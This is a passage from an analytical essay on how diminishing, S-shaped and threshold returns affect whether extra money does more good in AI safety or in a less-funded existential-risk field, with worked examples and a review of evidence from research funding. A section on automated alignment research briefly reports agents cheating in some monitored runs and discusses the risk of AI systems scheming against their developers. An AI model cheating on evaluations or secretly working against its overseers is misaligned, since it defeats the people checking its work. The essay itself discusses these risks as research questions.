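Suppose an analyst studies the small field directly and finds that 1% more money there also removes 0.1% of the risk. A million dollars then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points in either field. This is true at every value of η, because the analyst measured the slope at the present budget instead of inferring it from a field with 100 times the money.

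The last row of the table can't be right, because at that rate about $1 million would eliminate the small field's whole risk. High curvature on a common curve also has a more general problem. At η = 2, the total that unlimited further money could achieve is inversely proportional to current spending. Further money can remove at most 100% of the risk in a field at $10 million, so it can remove at most 1% in a field at $1 billion on the same curve. Anyone who uses η = 2 to favour the small field in this example must therefore accept that no amount of extra money could remove more than 1% of AI risk. At η = 1.5 the limit is 10%. Anyone who believes this should say so, because it is a much stronger claim than "returns diminish quickly".

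We can relax the assumption by letting one problem be bigger than the other. Suppose AI safety needs s times as much money as the other field to remove any given share of its risk. The break-even gap becomes:

break-even gap = (risk ratio × s^(η−1))^(1/η)

With a risk ratio of 100 and s = 10, the break-even gap is 1,000 instead of 10,000 at η = 0.5, and 32 instead of 10 at η = 2. If s is 100, the gap is 100 at every curvature. In the logarithmic case (η = 1), s has no effect, so someone who has only worked with logarithmic returns could easily miss that the other rows depend on the relative sizes of the two problems.

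Funders treat different kinds of work as having different returns curves. In *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, Berger and Oehlsen (2023) explain why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) thought the value of extra money fell more slowly at GiveWell than elsewhere. One reason is that GiveWell's charities often buy goods such as medicines and vitamin supplements, which scale more easily than research or advocacy. The other is that GiveWell has many other donors. In 2023 it expected to raise about $421 million from them in 2024, while Open Philanthropy planned to give $100 million a year.

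The second reason applies even if the curves are identical. If Open Philanthropy doubled its $100 million, GiveWell's total would rise by 19%. With the curvature Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, 0.375, the marginal return would fall by about 6%. If Open Philanthropy were the only donor, the marginal return would fall by 23%. A funder's own experience of diminishing returns is therefore a poor guide to η unless the funder knows how much everyone else gives.

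### Estimates of curvature from research funding

The figure of 0.375 comes from *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause*, which explains how Open Philanthropy compared grants. For research and advocacy, which depend more on people, Open Philanthropy started by assuming that returns are closer to logarithmic. These are working assumptions, but the distinction between buying goods and hiring people seems useful for existential risk too. Most AI safety work is research or advocacy, whereas a stockpile of protective equipment for a pandemic is more like a supply of vitamin supplements, at least until manufacturers run short.

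For research, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of new drugs. The number of newly approved drugs in the US has grown roughly linearly over time, while the resources going into them have grown exponentially. Rescher found the same pattern for scientific discoveries, and it fits an η of 1. But Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether the loss of easy discoveries explains the whole pattern. If clinical trials became more expensive for other reasons, approvals per dollar would fall even if good drugs were as easy to find as ever. Because spending rose over time, the trend alone doesn't show how many more drugs a larger budget would have produced in any particular year.

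Wagner-Döbler's study of 19th-century science, which found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones, has the same difficulty. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* also reports that the relationship between the numbers of researchers and first-rate contributors fluctuates strongly over time, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science moves in cycles. A single value of η is at best an average over those cycles. Cotton-Barratt also doubts how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks a field's progress.

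If existential-risk fields follow this pattern, returns in small, new fields have lower curvature than returns in large, established ones. Suppose returns follow a square root until a field spends $100 million a year and are logarithmic after that. Between $10 million and $1 billion, the marginal return then falls by a factor of about 32, compared with 100 if returns were logarithmic throughout. In the running example, the next dollar would do about three times as much good in AI safety as in the other field, and the break-even gap would be about 320.

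A larger body of evidence concerns the size of individual grants. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give large grants to a few scientists or smaller ones to many. Twenty-four of the papers had data on funding size and research performance, and 19 looked specifically at grant size. In 17 of the 19, larger grants had no discernible effect, had a negative effect, or had returns that levelled off or diminished above some threshold. The other two found positive effects but didn't check whether returns diminished.

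The thresholds differ widely. Berg's analysis of 2,938 grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences found only modest gains above about $250,000–300,000 per laboratory, and falling output above about $750,000. Doyle and colleagues studied 1,755 mental health grants and found diminishing returns for basic research only above about $4.5 million. Most of the 24 studies counted papers or citations, and ten relied on simple correlations between funding and output.

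This is good evidence that a laboratory can have too much money, but it is weak evidence about a whole field. When returns diminish in one laboratory, a funder can support another, and Aagaard and colleagues find that most of the literature favours doing that. If many capable researchers lack funding, a field can have almost constant returns even though returns diminish sharply in every laboratory. How quickly returns diminish in AI safety therefore depends partly on how many such researchers it has.

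One study in the review, by Danthi and colleagues, comes closer to this question. It compared 458 heart, lung and blood research grants from the regular budget with 165 funded by the 2009 US economic stimulus. Citation impact per million dollars was similar in the two groups. However, going by the median grant in each group, the stimulus increased funding by only about a fifth. Even with logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar would have fallen by only about 17%, which is hard to detect in citation data.

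### The NIH budget increase

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides a larger test, because its budget doubled around the turn of the century. In the working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) matched scientists who received their first R01, the agency's main research grant, with similar scientists who hadn't yet received one. He did this for grants made before the increase and for grants made towards its end. The two sets contained 14,547 scientists.

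With the larger budget, first-time recipients published 14% fewer papers in the five years after the award. Those papers received 16% fewer citations and were 9% less novel, measured by new combinations of scientific content. The declines were somewhat larger after Lerchenmueller accounted for grant size. He attributes them mainly to top scientists choosing safer projects once money was easier to get. The declines were 1.7 to 3 times as large for the top fifth of scientists as for the rest.

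Total scientific output could still have risen when the budget doubled, because these figures are for each funded scientist and the NIH also used the money to fund more projects. The average annual R01 grew by about 16%, so papers per grant dollar fell by about a quarter (0.86 ÷ 1.16 = 0.74). A fall of a quarter per doubling of the budget gives a very rough estimate for η of about 0.4. This estimate treats first-time recipients as typical of how the NIH spent its extra money, which they may not be.

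I'd be cautious about applying that figure to existential risk, even as a guess. If the best researchers shifted towards projects less likely to fail, the damage would be greater than you would estimate from the number of papers if safety depends on a few unusual ideas, but there might be none if it depends on a lot of careful, ordinary work.

### Research productivity and the choice of measure

In the best-known work on diminishing returns to research, Bloom and co-authors (2020) compared research effort across the US economy with the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Using data from 1930 to 2015, they estimated that each time productivity doubles, raising it by another 1% takes about five times as much research. Open Philanthropy used this estimate in a report on the social returns to research and development.

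This implies logarithmic returns if we count ideas, each of which raises productivity by 1%. The research needed for the next idea rises with productivity to the power 2.4, so it grows about fivefold each time productivity doubles. Adding up the research needed for successive ideas shows that productivity grows roughly as total research to the power 1/2.4, or 0.42. Each doubling of total research therefore raises productivity by about a third, which always takes the same number of ideas. As Open Philanthropy puts it, if the 100th year of one researcher's work finds a hundredth of an idea, the 200th finds a two-hundredth.

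But if we count the absolute level of productivity, the same data give an η of about 0.58. Each doubling of research raises productivity by about a third of its current level, so each doubling adds more than the last. With a risk ratio of 100, the break-even gap is 100 if we count ideas and about 2,800 if we count the level of productivity. Neither measure obviously behaves like existential risk.

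The estimate also depends on how much of the growth came from research. Open Philanthropy attributes only 40% to research and development, and the rest to things like new businesses, learning on the job and better use of existing resources. If those other sources weakened during the period, someone who credits research with all of the growth will overestimate how much harder ideas have become to find.

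In Bloom and co-authors' model, returns also diminish within a single year because people duplicate each other's work. Open Philanthropy follows them in assuming that a year's progress is proportional to that year's research raised to the power 0.75, so doubling the annual budget produces 68% more progress. This gives an η of 0.25 for annual spending. Open Philanthropy knows of no data that settle the exponent and thinks anything from 0.4 to 1 could be right, which would put η between 0 and 0.6. A field's returns can therefore diminish mildly as this year's budget grows but much more steeply as its total spending over time grows.

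Counts of drug approvals, papers or productivity gains don't measure risk removed, so even a reliable curve for discoveries would have to be converted into a curve for risk. Suppose each doubling of spending brings one important discovery, and each discovery removes 20% of the remaining risk. Successive doublings then remove 20%, 16% and 12.8% of the original risk. Returns measured in discoveries are logarithmic (η = 1), but returns measured in risk removed fall faster, with η at about 1.3. If discoveries are useful only in combination, the marginal return could instead rise for a time.

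All of these studies are also about research. A campaign for a treaty or a safety law has no measure comparable to papers per dollar, and its results may depend more on political timing than on how much others have already spent.

### Buying AI safety research with compute

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has depended heavily on skilled people. A larger budget can't quickly produce more experienced researchers, which is a reason to expect fairly steep diminishing returns. If AI agents can do the work, a funder can buy more of it by paying for computing power. Some alignment research would then become, in Open Philanthropy's terms, more like medicines and less like advocacy, and its returns could diminish more slowly.

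Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an early test of training a stronger AI model with guidance from a weaker one, as people may have to do with systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in another five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

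In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on a wider set of problems. They chose ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and assigned five agents to each. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and built on whatever scored best, for up to 48 hours or until the scores levelled off. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

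For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures their ideas covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. Agents are still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour (not counting the computing power to train the models) versus $150 for a researcher.

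When research becomes cheaper across a whole field, the next dollar becomes more valuable only if η is below 1. If all the work becomes k times cheaper, each dollar buys k times as much work, but so does each dollar of the field's existing budget, which moves the field further along its curve. The marginal return changes by a factor of k^(1−η). If k is 37.5, the ratio of $150 to $4, the next dollar becomes about six times as valuable at η = 0.5, keeps the same value at η = 1, and falls to about a sixth of its value at η = 1.5. A funder who starts using agents before others do gets more of the benefit, because the rest of the field hasn't yet moved along the curve. The true k could be quite different, because an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's.

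Agents could also change η itself, but the evidence suggests that extra compute has steeply diminishing returns too. One reason is that agents often try many ideas and keep the best. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in ideas adds less than the one before, so returns are slightly worse than logarithmic. Agents that learn from earlier attempts can do better.

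*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, models performance using the logarithm of the number of agents times the logarithm of the time they have, with a ceiling. The paper uses this formula partly because it has diminishing returns and a maximum, so the good fit is only weak evidence for a logarithm over other curves with those properties. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents that trained other models used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a simpler version. This brought clear gains on two easier benchmarks, mostly early. On a harder mathematics benchmark, using about 14 million more tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents mostly used the extra compute to refine their initial strategy, even when they needed a different one.

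*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, reports a more encouraging but very uncertain result. An agent set up to think longer was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the same model at its normal maximum, but cost 53% more. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking could have reduced the agent's efficiency or more than doubled it.

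These experiments also cover the part of the field where progress is easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues picked failures with existing benchmarks, and contrast these with problems where people struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Even with clear scores, monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The programme's final product would be a reliable estimate of the chance that the next system isn't scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The plan also requires that the first system isn't scheming, and more compute can't ensure this, although it can produce more research.

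If people still have to do part of the work, that part limits what compute can buy. Suppose 80% of the cost of alignment research comes from tasks that agents can do, and these become free. The remaining 20% costs as much as before, so the same budget buys at most five times as much research. Further growth then depends on hiring more people, and returns diminish as they did before.

The amount of work needed may also grow as AI systems get larger. Canale (2026) reanalysed data on training small language models to resist attacks in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. The compute needed to keep the attack success rate below 10% grew with model size to the power 0.6, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. This result measures the compute needed to meet a fixed standard on one kind of failure, so it doesn't give a value of η. It is more relevant to s, the relative size of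 the problem, which would rise over time if other failures behaved the same way.

Other existential-risk fields can use AI agents too, but tests of emergency food crops have to wait for plants to grow, while many alignment experiments run entirely on computers. If automation lowered only AI safety's curvature, it would mainly help the field absorb new money. A tenfold increase in the field's budget would cut the value of the next dollar to a tenth with logarithmic returns, but only to about a third with an η of 0.5.

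## Critical mass and thresholds of unknown size

On every curve so far, a dollar does at most as much good as the dollar before it. In some work, though, the first dollars do less good than some later ones. A field has a *critical mass* if work achieves little below a certain level of spending and has most of its effect around that level. The earlier COVID vaccine example fits this description, since $1 million gave almost no chance of producing one.

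How a critical mass affects the value of the next dollar depends on how much we know about the threshold. If a laboratory costs $300 million to build, the threshold is known, and $200 million buys no laboratory. In other fields progress is gradual but uneven, with small returns to early spending, large returns in the middle, and small returns again later, so the returns curve is a smooth S. With an open research question, there may be one level of spending at which somebody finds the answer, but nobody knows beforehand whether it is $10 million or $10 billion.

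A problem is *all-or-nothing* if work that stops short of the solution has no value. The laboratory and the research question are both all-or-nothing. A field on a smooth S-curve isn't, because it produces some benefit at every budget.

### Where a critical mass is plausible

Cotton-Barratt's examples of such research problems are building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) and writing down a concrete description of human values. Each needs to be solved only once, and there are few similar problems from which to estimate how much work it will take. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard, but planners can estimate the cost fairly well, and half the money buys about half the laptops. Splitting a research problem into parts doesn't necessarily help, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty,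 and a team that has finished nine steps out of ten may still have most of the work left.

A bill needs a majority to pass, so a campaign that persuades only 40% of legislators doesn't change the law. If campaigners knew exactly how everyone would vote, only the deciding votes would matter. They rarely know this, so each additional legislator they persuade raises the chance that the bill passes. Cotton-Barratt's model therefore applies to some political lobbying as well as research.

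New institutions take effort to set up. *A cause can be too neglected* discusses animal-welfare causes that almost nobody works on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Anyone starting there has to gather the basic facts, found an organisation staffed by beginners and persuade supporters to care about a problem they have never heard of. By contrast, a funder of suicide hotlines can give money to organisations that already run them. But the post calls this only a minor argument against new causes, because early work also shows whether a cause is promising.

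These costs are probably small compared with the budgets in this comparison. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, also expects increasing returns at first, but his example is the first $10,000 spent in a cause area, which he thinks mostly goes on setting priorities and getting organised. A field that spends $10 million a year has paid for that many times over. If it is still below a critical mass, it must lack something that costs much more than hiring and training its first staff.

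Feng makes the broader claim that returns follow an S-shaped curve in most real-life cases. In solar power, for example, investment lowers costs and builds supporting industries, which makes further investment more useful. Renewable energy, mostly solar, attracted a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng therefore places solar at the start of its rapid growth.

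However, falling costs are weak evidence of a critical mass. For many products, each doubling of production cuts the cost by about the same percentage. Cotton-Barratt shows that logarithmic returns to learning would produce this pattern if producers learn in proportion to how much they make and separate improvements multiply. An S-shaped graph of adoption over time also differs from an S-shaped graph of results against spending.

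### An S-curve with a known threshold

A simple formula for an S-curve is

f = R² ÷ (R² + T²)

where R is a field's spending, f is the share of the risk removed and T is the threshold, at which half the risk is gone. Suppose T is $100 million:

| Spending | Share of the risk removed | Further share removed per extra $1 million | Further share removed by 1% more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
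| $10 million | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| $10 billion | 99.99% | 0.000002% | 0.0002% |

The marginal rates in the third column rise until spending reaches about $58 million, then fall. The next table compares two fields on this curve, one with 100 times the budget of the other. Its last column assumes that AI safety is the larger field and that AI poses 100 times the risk.

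| Smaller budget | Larger budget | Share removed by the smaller field's next dollar, relative to the larger field's | Where the next dollar does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 million | 1/25 | AI safety, by 2,500 times |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 100 | Equal |
| $100 million | $10 billion | 250,000 | Other field, by 2,500 times |

The funding gap is 100 in every row, so it can't be why the results differ. In the top row, the smaller field is far below the threshold and the larger one has just reached it. In the bottom row, the smaller field is at the threshold, while the larger one has almost no work left.

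The previous section's curvature, η, is close to −1 far below the threshold, where doubling a budget doubles the value of the next dollar. Far above the threshold, η is close to 3, and doubling a budget cuts that value to an eighth. If one field's budget is a hundred times another's, the smaller field's next dollar is therefore a hundredth as productive as the larger field's when both are far below the threshold, and a million times as productive when both are far above it.

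The tie in the middle row matches the logarithmic result only by coincidence. One budget is a tenth of the threshold and the other is ten times it, and at those two points 1% more money removes the same share of the risk. With the same budgets, the comparison would favour AI safety by a factor of 2,500 if T were $1 billion, and the other field by the same factor if T were $10 million. By contrast, a tenfold error in the risk ratio changes the comparison only tenfold.

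The two fields may also have different thresholds. If AI safety's threshold is 100 times the other field's, both fields are at the same point on their curves, so the break-even gap is again the risk ratio.

A larger budget also doesn't show that a field has passed its threshold. One commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* placed AI research at the far left of the curve, because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and research papers only informed more research papers. The first reason is now out of date, but someone could still believe that AI safety needs far more resources before its work makes much difference. On an S-curve, that would be a reason to favour AI safety over a field even further below its own threshold.

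These calculations count only the risk that a field's work could remove, measured before any of that work began. This limits where AI safety can be on the curve. At ten times its threshold, the field would already have removed 99% of that risk. Someone who still estimates AI risk at 10% must think either that the field hasn't come that far or that its work can't remove most of the remaining risk. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in rough calculations of this kind, gives the second view some support. It argues that no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero.

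### A threshold of unknown size

Nobody has a good estimate of T for an existential risk. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats a problem's difficulty, D, as unknown but assigns probabilities to its possible values. In his model, somebody solves the problem once total spending reaches D, and there is no benefit before then.

Suppose we think D lies somewhere between x and y and have no idea where. A belief that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, or *log-uniform*, treats every tenfold range between x and y as equally likely. The chance that the problem is solved by the time spending reaches z is then the fraction of the logarithmic range that z has covered:

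chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Differentiating this gives the chance that the next dollar solves the problem:

marginal chance = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, ln(y/x) is about 9.2, and each doubling of spending adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Expected returns are logarithmic, as they were for a field of many separate problems, but here people see no success for years and then a solution, rather than steady progress. The smooth curve therefore describes only what a funder should expect beforehand.

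The same reasoning applies to an S-curve whose threshold, T, is unknown. Each possible value of T puts the steep part at a different budget. If T is log-uniform, the average of these curves is logarithmic, except near the ends of T's range.

Cotton-Barratt treats log-uniform beliefs as an approximation. He argues that if someone is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the difficulty, their beliefs will form a broad, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly flat over short distances. In his illustration, the flat version is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He suggests that someone is uncertain enough for the approximation if they assign no more than a 30% probability to any single tenfold range of difficulty. A log-uniform belief meets this condition if y is at least about 2,200 times x.

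The S-curve with a $100 million threshold fails this test badly. If we treat f as the probability that D is below R, the curve puts 82% of the probability between $32 million and $316 million. Replacing the exponent 2 in the formula with 0.54 gives a much flatter S, with only about 30% in that range. The next table shows how much more of its risk the smaller field's next dollar removes when the budgets are $10 million and $1 billion:

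| Threshold T | Exponent 2 | Exponent 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 250,000 times | 350 times |
| $100 million | 100 times | 100 times |
| $1 billion | 1/25 | 28 times |

A tenfold change in the threshold now alters the result by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 2,500. The flatter curve's curvature stays between about 0.5 and 1.5, so it is never far from the logarithmic case. Anyone who uses a critical mass to argue for a very different answer is therefore claiming to know roughly where the threshold is.

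### What failure so far adds

The formula for the marginal chance describes beliefs before any work starts. If a field has already spent z and hasn't solved its problem, D must be greater than z. Ruling out the lower values makes each of the remaining ones more likely, and the formula becomes:

marginal chance after failure = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose that the upper limit is $10 billion for both problems, and that AI safety has spent $1 billion without success and the other field $10 million. A further $1 million then has about a 0.043% chance of solving the AI problem and a 1.45% chance of solving the other. The chance is 33 times higher in the other field, although AI safety has spent 100 times as much. If AI poses 100 times the risk, the next dollar does three times as much good in AI safety as in the other field.

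The gap matters less because AI safety's failure gives more information about the threshold. With x at $1 million, the original belief gave a 75% chance that AI safety's $1 billion would be enough, so its failure rules out values that held three-quarters of the probability and makes the remaining values four times as likely. The other field's $10 million had only a 25% chance of being enough, so its failure makes the remaining values a third more likely.

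The result depends on the upper limit:

| Upper limit on difficulty | What a hundredfold gap is worth |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 13 times |
| $10 billion | 33 times |
| $100 billion | 50 times |
| $1 trillion | 60 times |

A firm limit can prevent the fields from ever breaking even. With the limit at $10 billion and the other field's spending at $10 million, more spending on AI safety widens the funding gap but also brings AI safety closer to certain success. The other field's advantage peaks at 53 times, when AI safety has spent about $3.7 billion. With a risk ratio of 100, no increase in AI safety spending would therefore be enough to favour the other field.

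That conclusion depends on being very confident that $10 billion would be enough. Suppose each problem started with only a 50% chance of being solvable within that limit. Failure then also makes the problem look less solvable. After $1 billion without success, the chance that AI safety can succeed by $10 billion falls from 50% to 20%. For the less-funded field, it falls only to 43%. With both effects of failure included, a hundredfold gap in spending makes the next dollar about 71 times as valuable in the less-funded field. The less likely a solution seemed at the start, the closer this figure is to 100.

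The update also assumes that AI safety is one all-or-nothing problem. If the field consists of many problems and has solved some of them, then some of its past spending has succeeded, and there is no reason to apply this formula. In that case, returns are still roughly logarithmic, and an extra dollar is still worth 100 times as much in a field with a hundredth of the funding, if the two fields are equally tractable. Choosing one description over the other changes this ratio by a factor of about three when the limit is $10 billion.

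### Beliefs with no upper limit

Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who knows nothing at all about the scale of a problem. Their beliefs should have the same shape whether they measure difficulty in thousands or billions of dollars, which means the beliefs follow a power law. After z of unsuccessful spending, the difficulty has a *Pareto distribution*:

chance that D is greater than w = (z/w)^α

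The number α controls how quickly higher difficulties become unlikely. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is α ÷ z, where z is the amount already spent. If α is the same for both fields and one has spent 100 times as much as the other, the next dollar is exactly 100 times as likely to solve the problem in the field that has spent less, whatever the two totals are.

The Pareto version differs most clearly from the log-uniform version in the chance of success from the next doubling of spending. With an α of 0.15, that chance is 10% at every level of spending. In the log-uniform example with a $10 billion limit, it is 10% for the field that has spent $10 million and 30% for the field that has spent $1 billion, because the larger field is closer to the limit. The Pareto version has no limit, so the chance doesn't rise as a field spends more without success.

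Fallenstein and Mennen proposed the Pareto version for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI. Cotton-Barratt thinks the shape of such a distribution is hard to work out from first principles, though data on solved problems might help. He expects most people to find an upper limit easier to think about than α. He objects that the Pareto version gives a real chance of success at any moment, even when researchers can see they aren't close, and that it treats every problem as solvable.

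### The error of a single best guess

Replacing a range of possible difficulties with a single number can produce a very different answer from the same beliefs. For example, a log-uniform distribution from $1 million to $10 billion has an average of about $1.09 billion. An analyst who uses this average as the threshold, and sees that AI safety has spent $1 billion, will conclude that another $100 million is certain to solve the problem. Under the full distribution, the chance is about 4%, so the analyst overstates it by a factor of 24.

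If the analyst first rules out every difficulty below $1 billion, the average rises to $3.9 billion, and the same $100 million now seems to achieve nothing. In the other field, where $10 million has been spent, a threshold of $1.09 billion makes another $90 million look pointless, although it has a one-in-three chance of success.

People often make a milder version of this mistake when arguing about all-or-nothing problems. They think a field will probably fall slightly short, and conclude that one more push would make the difference. That would be right if they knew the threshold, but even moderate uncertainty about it removes most of the push's apparent value. If the problem is still unsolved after $1 billion and could take anything up to $2 billion, another $100 million has a 14% chance of solving it. With an upper limit of $10 billion the chance is 4%, and with $100 billion it is 2%.

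A small chance of success can still justify the work. A 4% chance of eliminating a 10% existential risk reduces the expected risk by 0.4 percentage points. But the funder should expect that the money probably won't be what solves the problem.

### When others will provide the rest

It can make sense to give the next dollar some chance of solving a problem even when the solution is obviously years away. An extra $100 won't produce a working fusion reactor today, but it can help one arrive sooner if other people keep funding the work.

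Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders don't change their plans in response to the extra spending. If they are spending R dollars a year when the problem is solved, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R years. An extra $1 million therefore brings it forward by about nine hours for AI safety at $1 billion a year, and by about five weeks for a field at $10 million a year. The two gains are equal if AI carries 100 times as much risk as the other field's problem in any given period.

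He applies the model to nuclear fusion as a rough illustration. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that fusion would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current level. An extra dollar of research is then worth about $22, even though it has almost no chance of solving fusion on the day someone spends it.

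So early money is wasted only if the field never reaches its threshold. That is a much greater risk for a small field with a flat budget and no prospect of new funders than for one whose budget is growing.

An existential catastrophe may also arrive before the solution does, so the total spent by that date has to be enough. Suppose AI safety's total will grow from $1 billion to $5 billion by then, and the other field's from $10 million to $20 million. If neither problem takes more than $10 billion to solve, an extra $1 million is about 83 times as likely to make the difference in the other field, compared with 33 times if we look only at past spending. The ratio rises because AI safety's spending grows faster, which makes an extra dollar there less likely to be decisive.

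### When the threshold is known well enough

Cotton-Barratt describes two kinds of knowledge that should lead a funder away from the logarithmic curve, and they have opposite effects.

Some problems have a known minimum cost. Suppose a solution requires a $100 million facility as well as research that could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion. A field with $10 million can't succeed, and its next dollar is useful only if more money will follow, so the logarithmic rule would greatly overestimate that dollar's value. Just above the minimum, the rule's estimate is too low. A field that has spent $110 million has paid for the facility and done $10 million of research, so its next dollar is 11 times as likely to produce a solution as the rule implies. At $1 billion, the next dollar is only 11% more likely to do so than the rule implies.

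This can reverse a comparison between fields. Suppose AI safety and another field both need such a facility, and AI safety has spent $1 billion. If the other field has spent $10 million, it gets no advantage from having spent a hundredth as much. If it has spent $110 million, AI safety has spent only about nine times as much, but the other field's next dollar is 90 times as likely to solve its problem as AI safety's is (before updating on the failure of past spending).

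The other kind of knowledge is that a slow method is sure to work. Suppose a $1 billion programme would definitely solve a problem, but there is a 50% chance that a shortcut exists, costing anywhere between $1 million and $1 billion. Each doubling of spending then adds five percentage points to the chance of success, and completing the programme adds the remaining 50. When the programme is nearly complete, a funder should ignore the logarithmic rule and look at how much more is needed to finish it.

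Less precise knowledge also counts, such as a rough set of comparable projects or a way to measure progress. Cotton-Barratt's formula for tractability includes an adjustment, θ, for whether a field is in a range where success is plausible at all. Setting θ near zero removes almost all the value of the next dollar. A critic who uses θ to argue against funding a small field should be able to name what the field can't yet afford and roughly what it costs. A general sense that the field is too small isn't enough, because the log-uniform range already includes the possibility that the problem needs a thousand times more money.

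## Increasing returns and funding in large blocks

A field on the lower part of an S-curve has *increasing returns*, meaning that over some range of spending each further dollar achieves more than the one before. A network of disease-monitoring stations might have increasing returns if its main benefit comes from comparing readings. Ten stations allow 45 comparisons between pairs and 20 allow 190, so doubling the spending would produce about four times the benefit.

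Fixed costs can make the average return rise with the budget even when the marginal return is constant, so they are easily confused with increasing returns. Suppose a laboratory costs $5 million to equip and each test then costs $10,000. A budget of $6 million pays for 100 tests at an average of $60,000 each, while $15 million pays for 1,000 tests at $15,000 each. The laboratory has *economies of scale*, because its average cost falls as it does more tests. But once it is equipped, each additional $10,000 buys one test, so the marginal return is constant. Doubling the budget from $15 million to $30 million more than doubles the number of tests, to 2,500, but only because the laboratory doesn't have to be equipped again. Returns would be increasing if each additional test were cheaper or more useful than the last, perhaps because a larger staff can specialise.

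New supporters of a growing movement may recruit others, which makes every recruit more valuable, but returns increase only if the next recruit costs less or contributes more than the last.

### When neglect counts against a field

If the share of a risk removed grows as spending to the power 1.5, the marginal return grows as the square root of spending. Suppose two fields are on the same curve and one has 100 times the money of the other. The next dollar then removes ten times as large a share of the risk in the larger field, so it does ten times as much good there if the risks are equal. If the larger field is AI safety and AI also poses 100 times the risk, the dollar does 1,000 times as much good there. It would do equal good in the smaller field only if that field's risk were ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe.

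The small field is 100 times as neglected as the large one, but the large one is 1,000 times as tractable. A funder who assumed the two were equally tractable would therefore overrate the small field by a factor of 1,000.

Returns like these can't last, because nobody can remove more than 100% of a risk. If $10 million removes 1%, then $100 million removes 32% and $215 million removes all of it. At $1 billion the formula gives ten times the whole risk, so a $10 million field and a $1 billion field can share a curve of this shape only if the smaller one has removed at most 0.1% of its risk. A field that has already removed a tenth of its risk can grow at most 4.6-fold before the formula reaches 100%, and its returns will probably start to fall before that. So if AI safety has already removed a large part of the risk, its returns can't keep rising through many more doublings of its budget.

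### A marginal dollar and a $90 million block

A *block* is a sum large enough to move a field along its returns curve, so its average effect per dollar differs from the effect of its first dollar. With increasing returns, the average can be much higher. In the invented example below, a block does more good in the other field even though the next dollar does more good in AI safety.

In this example, AI risk is 10%, AI safety spending is $1 billion, and each doubling of spending removes 10% of the risk. The other risk is 2%, and current spending on it is $10 million. The share of that risk removed grows with the square of spending and reaches 20% at $100 million, so current spending removes only 0.2%.

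At the present margin, $1 million spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.00144 percentage points. In the other field, it removes about 0.04% of a 2% risk, or 0.0008 percentage points. The reduction from AI safety is 1.8 times as large.

A $90 million block would bring the other field up to $100 million and remove a further 19.8% of its risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.396 percentage points. For AI safety, $90 million is 9% more money, or about an eighth of a doubling. It lowers the chance by 0.124 percentage points, less than a third as much. With a smaller risk in the other field, AI safety wins both comparisons:

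| Other risk | Where the next dollar does more good | Where a $90 million block does more good |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | AI safety, by 1.8 times | Other field, by 3.2 times |
| 0.1% | AI safety, by 36 times | AI safety, by 6.3 times |

The two comparisons disagree only if the other risk is between about 0.63% and 3.6%. Below that range both favor AI safety, and above it both favor the other field.

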